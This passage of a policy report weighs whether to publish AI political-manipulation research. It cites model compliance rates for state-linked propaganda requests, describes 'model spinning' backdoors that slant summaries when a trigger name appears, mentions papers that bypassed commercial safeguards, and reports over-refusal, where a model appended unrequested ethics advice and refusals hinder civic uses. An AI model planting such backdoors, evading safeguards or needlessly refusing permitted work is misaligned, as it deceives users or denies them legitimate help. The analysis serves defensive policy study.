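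Refusals have the same gap. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. They left out claims that a fact-checking model had rated true. They counted a model as complying if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. As a check, they also asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as Finland's entry into NATO. The table gives some of the results.

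| Model | Complied on harmful claims (%) | Complied on ordinary facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 |

A propagandist needs only one model that complies, and anyone can download the last three models in the table. Stricter refusals at one company therefore protect the public much less than a software patch does, because a patch repairs the product that contains the flaw. The tests were in English and measured only whether a model would write the post, so they don't show whether anyone would believe it.

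Refusals also hinder honest users. Claude Haiku scored only 70 per cent on ordinary facts because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the scoring system treated as weakening the claim. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models to refuse political persuasion, warns that too much refusal can restrict legitimate civic and educational uses. Its training data includes manipulative political prompts, so the team plans to release the data only for safety research.

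Platforms can look for suspicious accounts, machine-written text or signs of coordination (*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, 2026). The first two have become less reliable. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an experiment in which account detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of bots run by language models, and notes that text detectors struggle with short posts in several languages. Even with a perfect text detector, platforms would face a hard decision when real people post material that a central AI system wrote for them, which *IO Factory* (2026) calls cyborg propaganda.

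Looking for coordination is more promising than analysing the text of posts, because rewording them doesn't hide that 40 accounts always act together. But *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that analysts often find such campaigns only afterwards, and that operators change their behaviour to avoid detection. Reported accuracy can also overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends testing them on genuine users who post as often as bots do, and on a later election than the one in the training data.

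Platforms can see private records, such as where and when accounts log in. An attacker who reads a paper about generating comments does not learn which of these records a platform checks, so platforms keep this advantage after the method is published.

These defences support Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about readers' habits, but a manipulation also has to pass through a system that somebody runs. After Max Weiss's test in Idaho, officials could change how their website accepted comments without changing how people judge them. Survey companies can check respondents' identities. Publication is more likely to help defenders when a manipulation depends on entry points like these, and less likely when it spreads through open conversation on many sites.

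### The framework applied to two publications

Attackers probably had not thought of model spinning before Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published it in 2021, since the researchers presented it as the first attack of its kind. Their paper and code contained everything needed to run the attack, so the people who gained most were competent machine learning engineers who would not have thought of the method themselves.

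Defenders also did not know that a model's summaries could be slanted only when one particular name appeared, so a newsroom or platform could hardly have searched for such a slant. Existing detectors looked for a trigger that changed a right answer into a wrong one, but a summary has no single right answer. The paper included a detector as well as a warning. The detector needed a list of suspected names, but it was easy to deploy widely because a platform could run it centrally and many summarising bots on Twitter and Reddit had public interfaces that a tester could query.

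On these factors, publishing the idea and the detector probably helped defenders more than attackers. A slanted model is dangerous mainly because its users don't suspect it, and publication makes them more likely to. The case for publishing the code is weaker. The code saved other researchers time, but it also made the method usable by less skilled attackers, and defenders could have tested the detector without it on a few slanted models kept under structured access.

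Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the whole line of research a paper belongs to, because later work may remove the limitations that make the first version seem safe. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but CTRL and Grover soon let users specify what they wanted. Planting a slant in a model became much easier within two years of the model spinning paper, but the same line of research also led to better detectors. Looking further ahead therefore raises the estimated benefit to both attackers and defenders.

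The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders is different for the persuasion-training method that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. Its central idea was already familiar, since developers had long used scoring models to choose between a chatbot's possible replies. Attackers lacked the conversations used to train the scoring model. The method would be most useful to a firm with good engineers but no money to pay tens of thousands of participants.

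The experiments may understate what such a firm could achieve. The scoring model could choose only among replies written under the same instruction, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that letting it choose among replies written under different instructions would work better.

Defenders gain more from the findings than from the training method. Each additional factual claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. Without building a more persuasive chatbot, an AI company can use these findings to decide what to monitor, and an election authority can warn voters that a chatbot that confidently makes many factual claims may get many of them wrong.

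Publishing the findings therefore helps defenders more, while publishing the full method helps attackers slightly more. The attackers' advantage is small because a written instruction to use facts produced a similar gain. Whether to publish the record of conversations is a harder decision. Releasing it would save an imitator the greatest expense, but it would also let other researchers study which arguments mislead people. Giving those researchers access on a university's server, without distributing copies, would preserve most of that benefit.

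### A calculation with invented numbers

The factors can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose *L* is the number of attacks that would succeed without the publication, *A* is the number of extra attacks the publication makes possible, and *P* is the share of all attacks that the resulting defence stops. Without publication, *L* attacks succeed. With it, (*L* + *A*) × (1 − *P*) succeed. The net benefit is the difference:

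Net benefit = *P* × *L* − *A* × (1 − *P*)

The first term is the number of old attacks that the defence prevents, and the second is the number of new attacks that get past it. Publication leaves the total number of successful attacks unchanged when *P* = *A* / (*A* + *L*).

The numbers in this example are invented. A team is deciding whether to publish a way to fill local forums with fake residents. Over the next two years, 40 forums would be attacked this way even if the team didn't publish. The paper would reach 200 people who want to misuse the method, but 60 per cent of them would have had it anyway. A quarter of the other 80 could make it work, and each would attack one forum, adding 20 attacks.

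For the defence, there is a 70 per cent chance that moderators would not otherwise have learned about the method and an 80 per cent chance that somebody then builds a filter. The filter stops 75 per cent of attacks on forums that use it, but only 20 per cent of forums install it. Multiplying these gives a *P* of 8.4 per cent. The net benefit is about −15, so publication leads to about 15 more successful attacks.

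The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change (invented numbers) | Net benefit (attacks prevented) |
|---|---|
| None | −15.0 |
| Moderators had no other way to learn of the method | −12.8 |
| Somebody is certain to build a filter | −13.7 |
| The filter stops every attack where forums use it | −13.3 |
| Only 5 per cent of the 80 people can make the method work, not 25 | −0.3 |
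| 95 per cent of attackers would have had the method anyway, not 60 | +1.1 |
| 90 per cent of forums install the filter, not 20 | +2.7 |

With these numbers, about 80 per cent of forums would have to install the filter before publication helped defenders as much as attackers. Even a perfect filter would not be enough without wider adoption. Adoption could reach that level if one company hosted most of the forums and could switch the filter on for all of them, but this would be unlikely if each forum depended on a volunteer to install it. A team in this position could do more good by persuading the hosting company to act before publication than by improving the filter.

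Withholding the code could produce something like the fifth row, where fewer attackers can use the method. The result is then almost zero, provided defenders can still build the filter from what the team publishes. The result also depends heavily on how common the attacks already are. If 300 forums would be attacked anyway, even the original weak defence would prevent more attacks than publication caused.

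A real team would have to guess most of these numbers, and two reasonable people could easily reach opposite answers. If they wrote down their guesses, they would at least see where they disagree.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often think withholding a method would do little to keep it from attackers, because they expect another group to publish the same work soon. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this expectation from the decision. They count the chance that attackers will discover the method themselves, but they want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams have the same method and each publishes because one of the other nine might, the method becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private.

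The best objection to withholding a method is that a team controls only its own decision. If other teams publish anyway, the team that withholds loses credit and delays other scientists' work, while attackers get the method elsewhere. Roughly this happened with GPT-2, when two students published a full-size copy while OpenAI was still withholding its own. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, much less than OpenAI's delay. The harm to a deceived voter is also the same whether the propagandist invented the method or read about it in a rival team's paper.

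Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This goes too far, because nobody can withhold what attackers can already read. Their rule is more useful when a team only predicts that a rival will publish the same method. The team can ask the rival to wait, and sometimes the rival will agree, as Connor Leahy did in 2019, but one refusal is enough to make the method public.

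The prediction is also a weaker argument for publishing than it seems, because defenders would read the rival's paper too. In the invented example, publishing had a small net benefit when 95 per cent of attackers would have had the method anyway. If attackers would have learned it from another team's paper, moderators probably would have too. Giving moderators the same 95 per cent chance of knowing the method changes the net benefit from +1.1 to −2.2. The first team's paper then makes little difference to security either way, which leaves the ordinary scientific reasons to publish.

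A team with good evidence that a rival will publish next month should warn defenders now. That evidence is a much weaker reason for the team to release its own code, which would only let attackers start a few weeks earlier.

### Open-weight models and coding agents

Shevlane and Dafoe described the Goldilocks zone before there were coding agents, AI systems that can write and run software from a description. These agents lower the skill level at both ends of the zone. Some people who could not have turned a paper into a working system now can, so the paper becomes useful to them. Others no longer need the paper because they can tell an agent what they want and have it work out the method.

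How much publication helps attackers probably depends on the method. CounterCloud combined familiar steps, such as finding articles and writing replies to them, so a person with the same aim could now ask an AI agent to do each step without having read about the project. Model spinning depended on an unusual idea, so an agent would have helped most after somebody had published it. For such papers, a thorough description now gives an attacker much of what the code used to provide, and withholding the code achieves less than it did in 2020.

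Attackers may not have to recognise which papers are useful to them. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can turn published papers into proposals for misuse, although the study only simulated carrying out the proposals.

Withholding weights matters less now that anyone can download a capable open-weight model. In 2019, having the weights of a fluent text generator saved an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Now an attacker can download a better model for free, and several of the open-weight models that Quelle and colleagues tested wrote most of the propaganda requested. Withholding weights still matters if a research team's model has learned something the free models lack, such as from thousands of people's reactions to its arguments. An attacker can have a coding agent write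 the software for such a study in a day, but would still have to recruit and pay the participants.

Defenders can use the same tools. A volunteer moderator could ask a coding agent to turn a published detector into a filter for the forum's software, a job that would have required a programmer in 2020. In the invented example, the answer depended most on the share of forums that install the filter. Coding agents would raise that share, although moderators would still have to hear about the paper.

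## Who decides, and do researchers follow the rules?

In research on political manipulation, the decision to publish a paper usually depends on the researchers' own guesses. This matters because someone else could put different guesses into the same calculation and reach a different decision. Universities, conferences, AI companies, funders and governments can also influence the decision, but each sees only part of the work, and several see it too late to stop a release.

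| Who | What they can see | When they act | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The whole system, but little of how others might use it | Throughout | Their own release, until a copy gets out |
| University ethics boards | The plan for treating participants | Before the study | Changes to the study, or a refusal |
| Conferences and journals | The paper, and any code that comes with it | After the work, and often after a first version is online | Rejection, or loss of published status |
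| AI companies | Requests to the models they host | During the experiment | Closed accounts, and limits on what their own staff publish |
| Funders | The proposal and progress reports | Before the work starts | Conditions on the money |
| Governments | What the law obliges people to report | Usually late | Fines, bans and secrecy orders |

Researchers know their system best, but the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that reviewed Salesforce's plans for CTRL, points out that few have training in risk assessment or know enough social science to foresee how others might use their work. It also lists incentives to publish or withhold work that are unrelated to public benefit. Academics have to publish to keep their jobs, and companies can gain influence by giving away software that others build on. Fear of blame and the wish to stay ahead of competitors favour secrecy.

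Funders can act earlier than anyone else outside the team. A funder could pay for a persuasion study on condition that the team decides, before it collects any data, who will get the prompts and weights. But grant conditions can also force a release. The Partnership gives the example of a team whose grant requires it to publish everything openly, but which realises halfway through the project that some of it is too risky to publish.

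Governments have the strongest powers, but they are also an interested party. A ministry that can block a paper on propaganda can also block one that examines the governing party's propaganda. Independent election authorities would be more credible judges, though few have the technical staff to assess a model.

### What ethics boards leave out

University ethics boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. The Partnership notes that these boards generally review a study before it begins, not when the team is about to publish. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as effects on public policy.

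That restriction is useful in political research, because without it a board could block a study whose policy implications its members disliked. But it also lets a board approve a persuasion experiment with well-paid, fully informed volunteers without asking what will happen to the chatbot afterwards. The volunteers face little risk, and the voters someone might later target with the same chatbot are not participants.

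Some studies never reach an ethics board. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their slanted summaries on a classifier instead of human readers, so they had no participants to protect. A board may also have little power over the matters it does review, as in Zurich, where the ethics committee could only advise.

A university could ask a second committee, whose members understand language models and elections, to review projects for possible misuse. The committee would need to see each project twice, before the team builds anything and again before release, because a system that looked harmless as a proposal may turn out to work very well.

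### Proposals for shared norms

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 prompted several attempts to write rules for the whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued that OpenAI had considered too narrow a set of dangers, mainly deliberate misuse and bias. Crootof proposed a broader assessment, in which researchers would ask who might be harmed, how large, likely and lasting the harm would be, how soon it might come, and whether it could be reversed. They would also consider the benefits lost by not publishing.

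One item on the list is especially relevant to political manipulation. Crootof wanted researchers to ask whether the people harmed would find out, trace the harm to its source and have some way to put it right. Fraud victims usually notice eventually that they have lost money, but a voter who changed their mind after talking to a language model posing as a neighbour will probably never find out. Complaints from victims are therefore a poor way to discover that publishing the research was a mistake.

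Crootof left open who should weigh benefits against harms, and thought that different kinds of harm might need different bodies. She was firmer that the field should agree on principles in advance, because political and commercial pressures favour immediate, concrete benefits over harms that are distant and widely spread. Without agreed principles, a laboratory can also exaggerate a danger to excuse secrecy that suits its business. She therefore wanted a laboratory that withholds a system to explain what the system can do and why it is staying private, so that outsiders can challenge a weak excuse. This helps only if outsiders have some evidence to work with, and EFF complained that they lacked it in the case of GPT-2.

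In May 2021, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- **Individual researchers** should disclose more about their work when they publish and make it normal to discuss the consequences.
- **Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier in a project and give credit to people who identify bad ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should make such consequences part of peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers.

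These recommendations would spread the work among people who see a project at different stages, but they do not give anyone the final decision. In its guidance, the Partnership also warns that publishing a list of possible misuses may give people ideas, and suggests that researchers could submit that discussion privately with their paper. It also proposes a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who would advise on difficult cases. That would be most useful to a small university team with no colleagues who have studied influence operations.

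Conferences had already begun writing their own requirements. Srikumar et al. (2022) complained in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* that conferences were doing this largely without coordination. The Partnership had described one possible result, in which a team withholds its training data for safety and a conference then rejects the paper under a policy that requires all data to be public.

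### What three conferences require

Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, researchers should say whether others could use their approach to impersonate public figures and influence political processes. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. NeurIPS also asks for enough information to reproduce the results, but it accepts descriptions in place of code, data or weights. A team could therefore keep a persuasive chatbot's weights private and still comply.

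Enforcement is light. At NeurIPS, if ordinary reviewers flag a paper, ethics reviewers comment on it and suggest changes. They cannot reject it, though the program chairs can in extreme cases. The *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* describes such rejections as rare and says that in past cases the conference gave the researchers guidance and invited them to resubmit. NeurIPS also lets researchers post a paper online before or during review, so if an ethics reviewer recommends removing the prompts in July, they may already have been public for months.

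The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language technology, relies more on a checklist, which includes a question about whether the paper discusses potential risks. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, and ACL conferences now publish the completed checklists with accepted papers. ACL's ethics chairs advise the program chairs, and ACL's *ethical review recommendations* say that ordinary reviewers should also feel free to reject a paper on ethical grounds.

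The checklist does not guarantee that anyone with expertise in misuse will look at a paper. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tell reviewers that a misinformation dataset does not need a full ethics review just because somebody could misuse it. Under the guidelines, work with marginalised communities, or material that could traumatise the people labelling it, is a better reason for one. This keeps the workload manageable, and many such datasets exist to train detectors. But it repeats the bias of university ethics boards by giving more attention to the people who label election propaganda than to the people who might later read it.

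USENIX Security, a large computer security conference, had the most demanding rules of the three in 2026. Every paper needed an ethics appendix that identified everyone the work might affect, including society at large, and described the harm that the research and its publication could do to them. Researchers had to justify doing the study and, separately, justify publishing it. USENIX warned that the right choice is sometimes not to publish, and that approval from a university board is not enough because such boards are not expected to know computer security well. The three-sentence ethics statements in the model spinning papers would have fallen well short of these requirements.

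The conference also required researchers to share their code and data at submission, or explain why they could not. An earlier version of the rules, USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, made failure to share grounds for immediate rejection, which is close to the conflict the Partnership had predicted. The 2026 rules allowed researchers to withhold material for several reasons, including to keep an attack from adversaries until defences are in place. A team with a manipulative chatbot would have no patch to wait for, so it would have to argue for keeping its prompts private indefinitely.

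USENIX's preliminary call for papers for 2027 still requires an appendix on open science but now only recommends one on ethics. A team submitting a paper on a propaganda generator would have to explain withholding its code, but could omit the appendix on what might happen if it released the code. If researchers follow the requirements as written, it is easier to publish everything than to withhold code.

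### Lessons from biology

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish dangerous results for much longer than language model researchers have. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile for pest control reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could use the same technique on smallpox. In 2004, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security specialists that could advise on individual experiments.

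The board's hardest case came in 2011, after two teams altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between mammals. The board advised the journals to leave out key details. A few months later it supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. By the time the board first gave advice, the laboratories had finished the experiments and other scientists had seen the manuscripts. The government then turned to funding, which gave it influence before the work began. It paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014, and from 2017 it reviewed the riskiest proposals before deciding whether to fund them.

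Persuasion researchers could copy the standing panel and the early review. The Partnership on AI also suggests borrowing from biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of its work. A study of how readers respond to a few printed slogans might need no special precautions, while a study that builds hundreds of autonomous accounts might need approval for each stage and a secure server.

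The comparison with biology has limits, however. The strongest way to influence biology research is through public funding, but private companies pay for the largest language models. Work on dangerous viruses also requires a specialised laboratory and organisms that authorities can list, whereas a propagandist needs only a laptop and produces sentences, which nobody can list in the same way.

The harms differ too, since nobody has a legitimate reason to spread smallpox, but honest campaigns exist to change people's minds. A panel that judged persuasion research would have to separate manipulation from effective argument, and people would suspect it of doing so along party lines. Even in biology, the official guidance was hard to use when deciding whether to publish, because scientists were supposed to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

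### Recognising a danger without reducing it

Written rules would matter less if researchers already took precautions. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors had built AI agents that break into computer systems. They recorded what each paper reported about ethics and release:

| What the paper reported | Share of 54 papers (%) |
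|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 91 |
| Recognition that others could misuse the system | 57 |
| Public release of the source code | 39 |
| At least one concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15 |
| Withheld code or controlled access, for security reasons | 7 |

Nearly all the teams protected their own laboratory, for example by running the agent on an isolated network, but far fewer did anything to protect the people a criminal might attack with it. Of the 31 papers that recognised the possibility of misuse, only seven reported a concrete countermeasure. Nine papers described getting around a commercial model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company. That omission matters for political research too, because a method for getting past a model's refusals can often be used to produce propaganda as easily as attack code.

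The 15 per cent figure counts only papers that reported disclosing a flaw, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to language models. Including general security advice raises the share to 33 per cent. Happe and Cito's most charitable reading assumes that every team that said nothing about its code withheld it to prevent misuse, which gives 70 per cent. Some teams may also have warned companies privately without mentioning it. The true share is probably between 15 and 70 per cent, and the papers alone don't contain enough information to narrow that range much further.

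Of the teams that released code or prompts, 70 per cent discussed misuse, compared with 44 per cent of teams that released neither. An ethics discussion is therefore a poor sign of a cautious release. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the figures don't measure how many researchers broke them. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap between discussing misuse and guarding against it, because a team can satisfy most of them by describing a danger. They want conferences to ask instead what a team has done to prevent misuse and what harm it has decided to accept.

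All of this concerns cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have published a similar count for persuasion or disinformation papers. The closest evidence covers language research as a whole. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyses the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, one of ACL's main conferences, and reports that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

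"Dismissed" is too strong. When asked whether their papers discussed risks, researchers answered an explicit "no" for only 223 of the 1,809 papers in the main part of the conference, so most of the 53 per cent were presumably marked "not applicable". The count does not separate papers for which that may be a fair answer, such as one on parsing Finnish verbs, from those for which it would be a bad one, such as a paper on fake voters.

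The quality of the answers is more worrying. About one in six authors who said "no" gave no explanation, although the checklist requires one. Some who said "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. In 15.5 per cent of the main-track checklists, at least one answer contradicted another. The researchers apparently knew ACL would publish their answers, so publicity alone did not make them careful.

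The persuasion and disinformation teams that have explained their choices don't follow one pattern. Liu and colleagues withheld their templates, while Yan and colleagues released their code and data. These are individual cases, and teams that explain themselves may be more careful than the rest. A proper audit, which two people could probably do in a few months, would collect every persuasion paper from several conferences over a few years, record which prompts, data, code and weights each team released and whom it warned, and ask the teams about anything the papers left out.

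### Company frameworks and European rules

AI companies' own rules on persuasion govern when a company may release a model, not what anyone may publish about it. In April 2025, two months after scoring its deep research system for persuasion, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

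The European Union sides with Google DeepMind on this. Companies can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most powerful models, the code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies have to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Harmful manipulation covers using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company that signs has to test for this, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI signed, so it still has to assess manipulation in Europe even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Meta, whose Llama models many persuasion researchers use,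 refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

None of these documents specifies what outside researchers should publish. The code comes closest. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against independent testers for publishing their findings, provided the testers meet certain conditions, including following the company's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure may delay publication by at most 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the finding would itself increase the danger. This gives a team that tests a hosted chatbot some of the protection that *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* called for, along with a rough timetable.

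A team that works with a downloaded model has no such procedure to follow. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a small university model would be far too small for the code's manipulation rules to apply anyway. If the team never ran an experiment on people, its ethics board would have nothing to review. If it posted its paper online without submitting it to a conference, no reviewer would see the paper first. The team could upload the weights of a working propaganda model the same day, and the first outsider able to object would probably be the operator of the website hosting the files.
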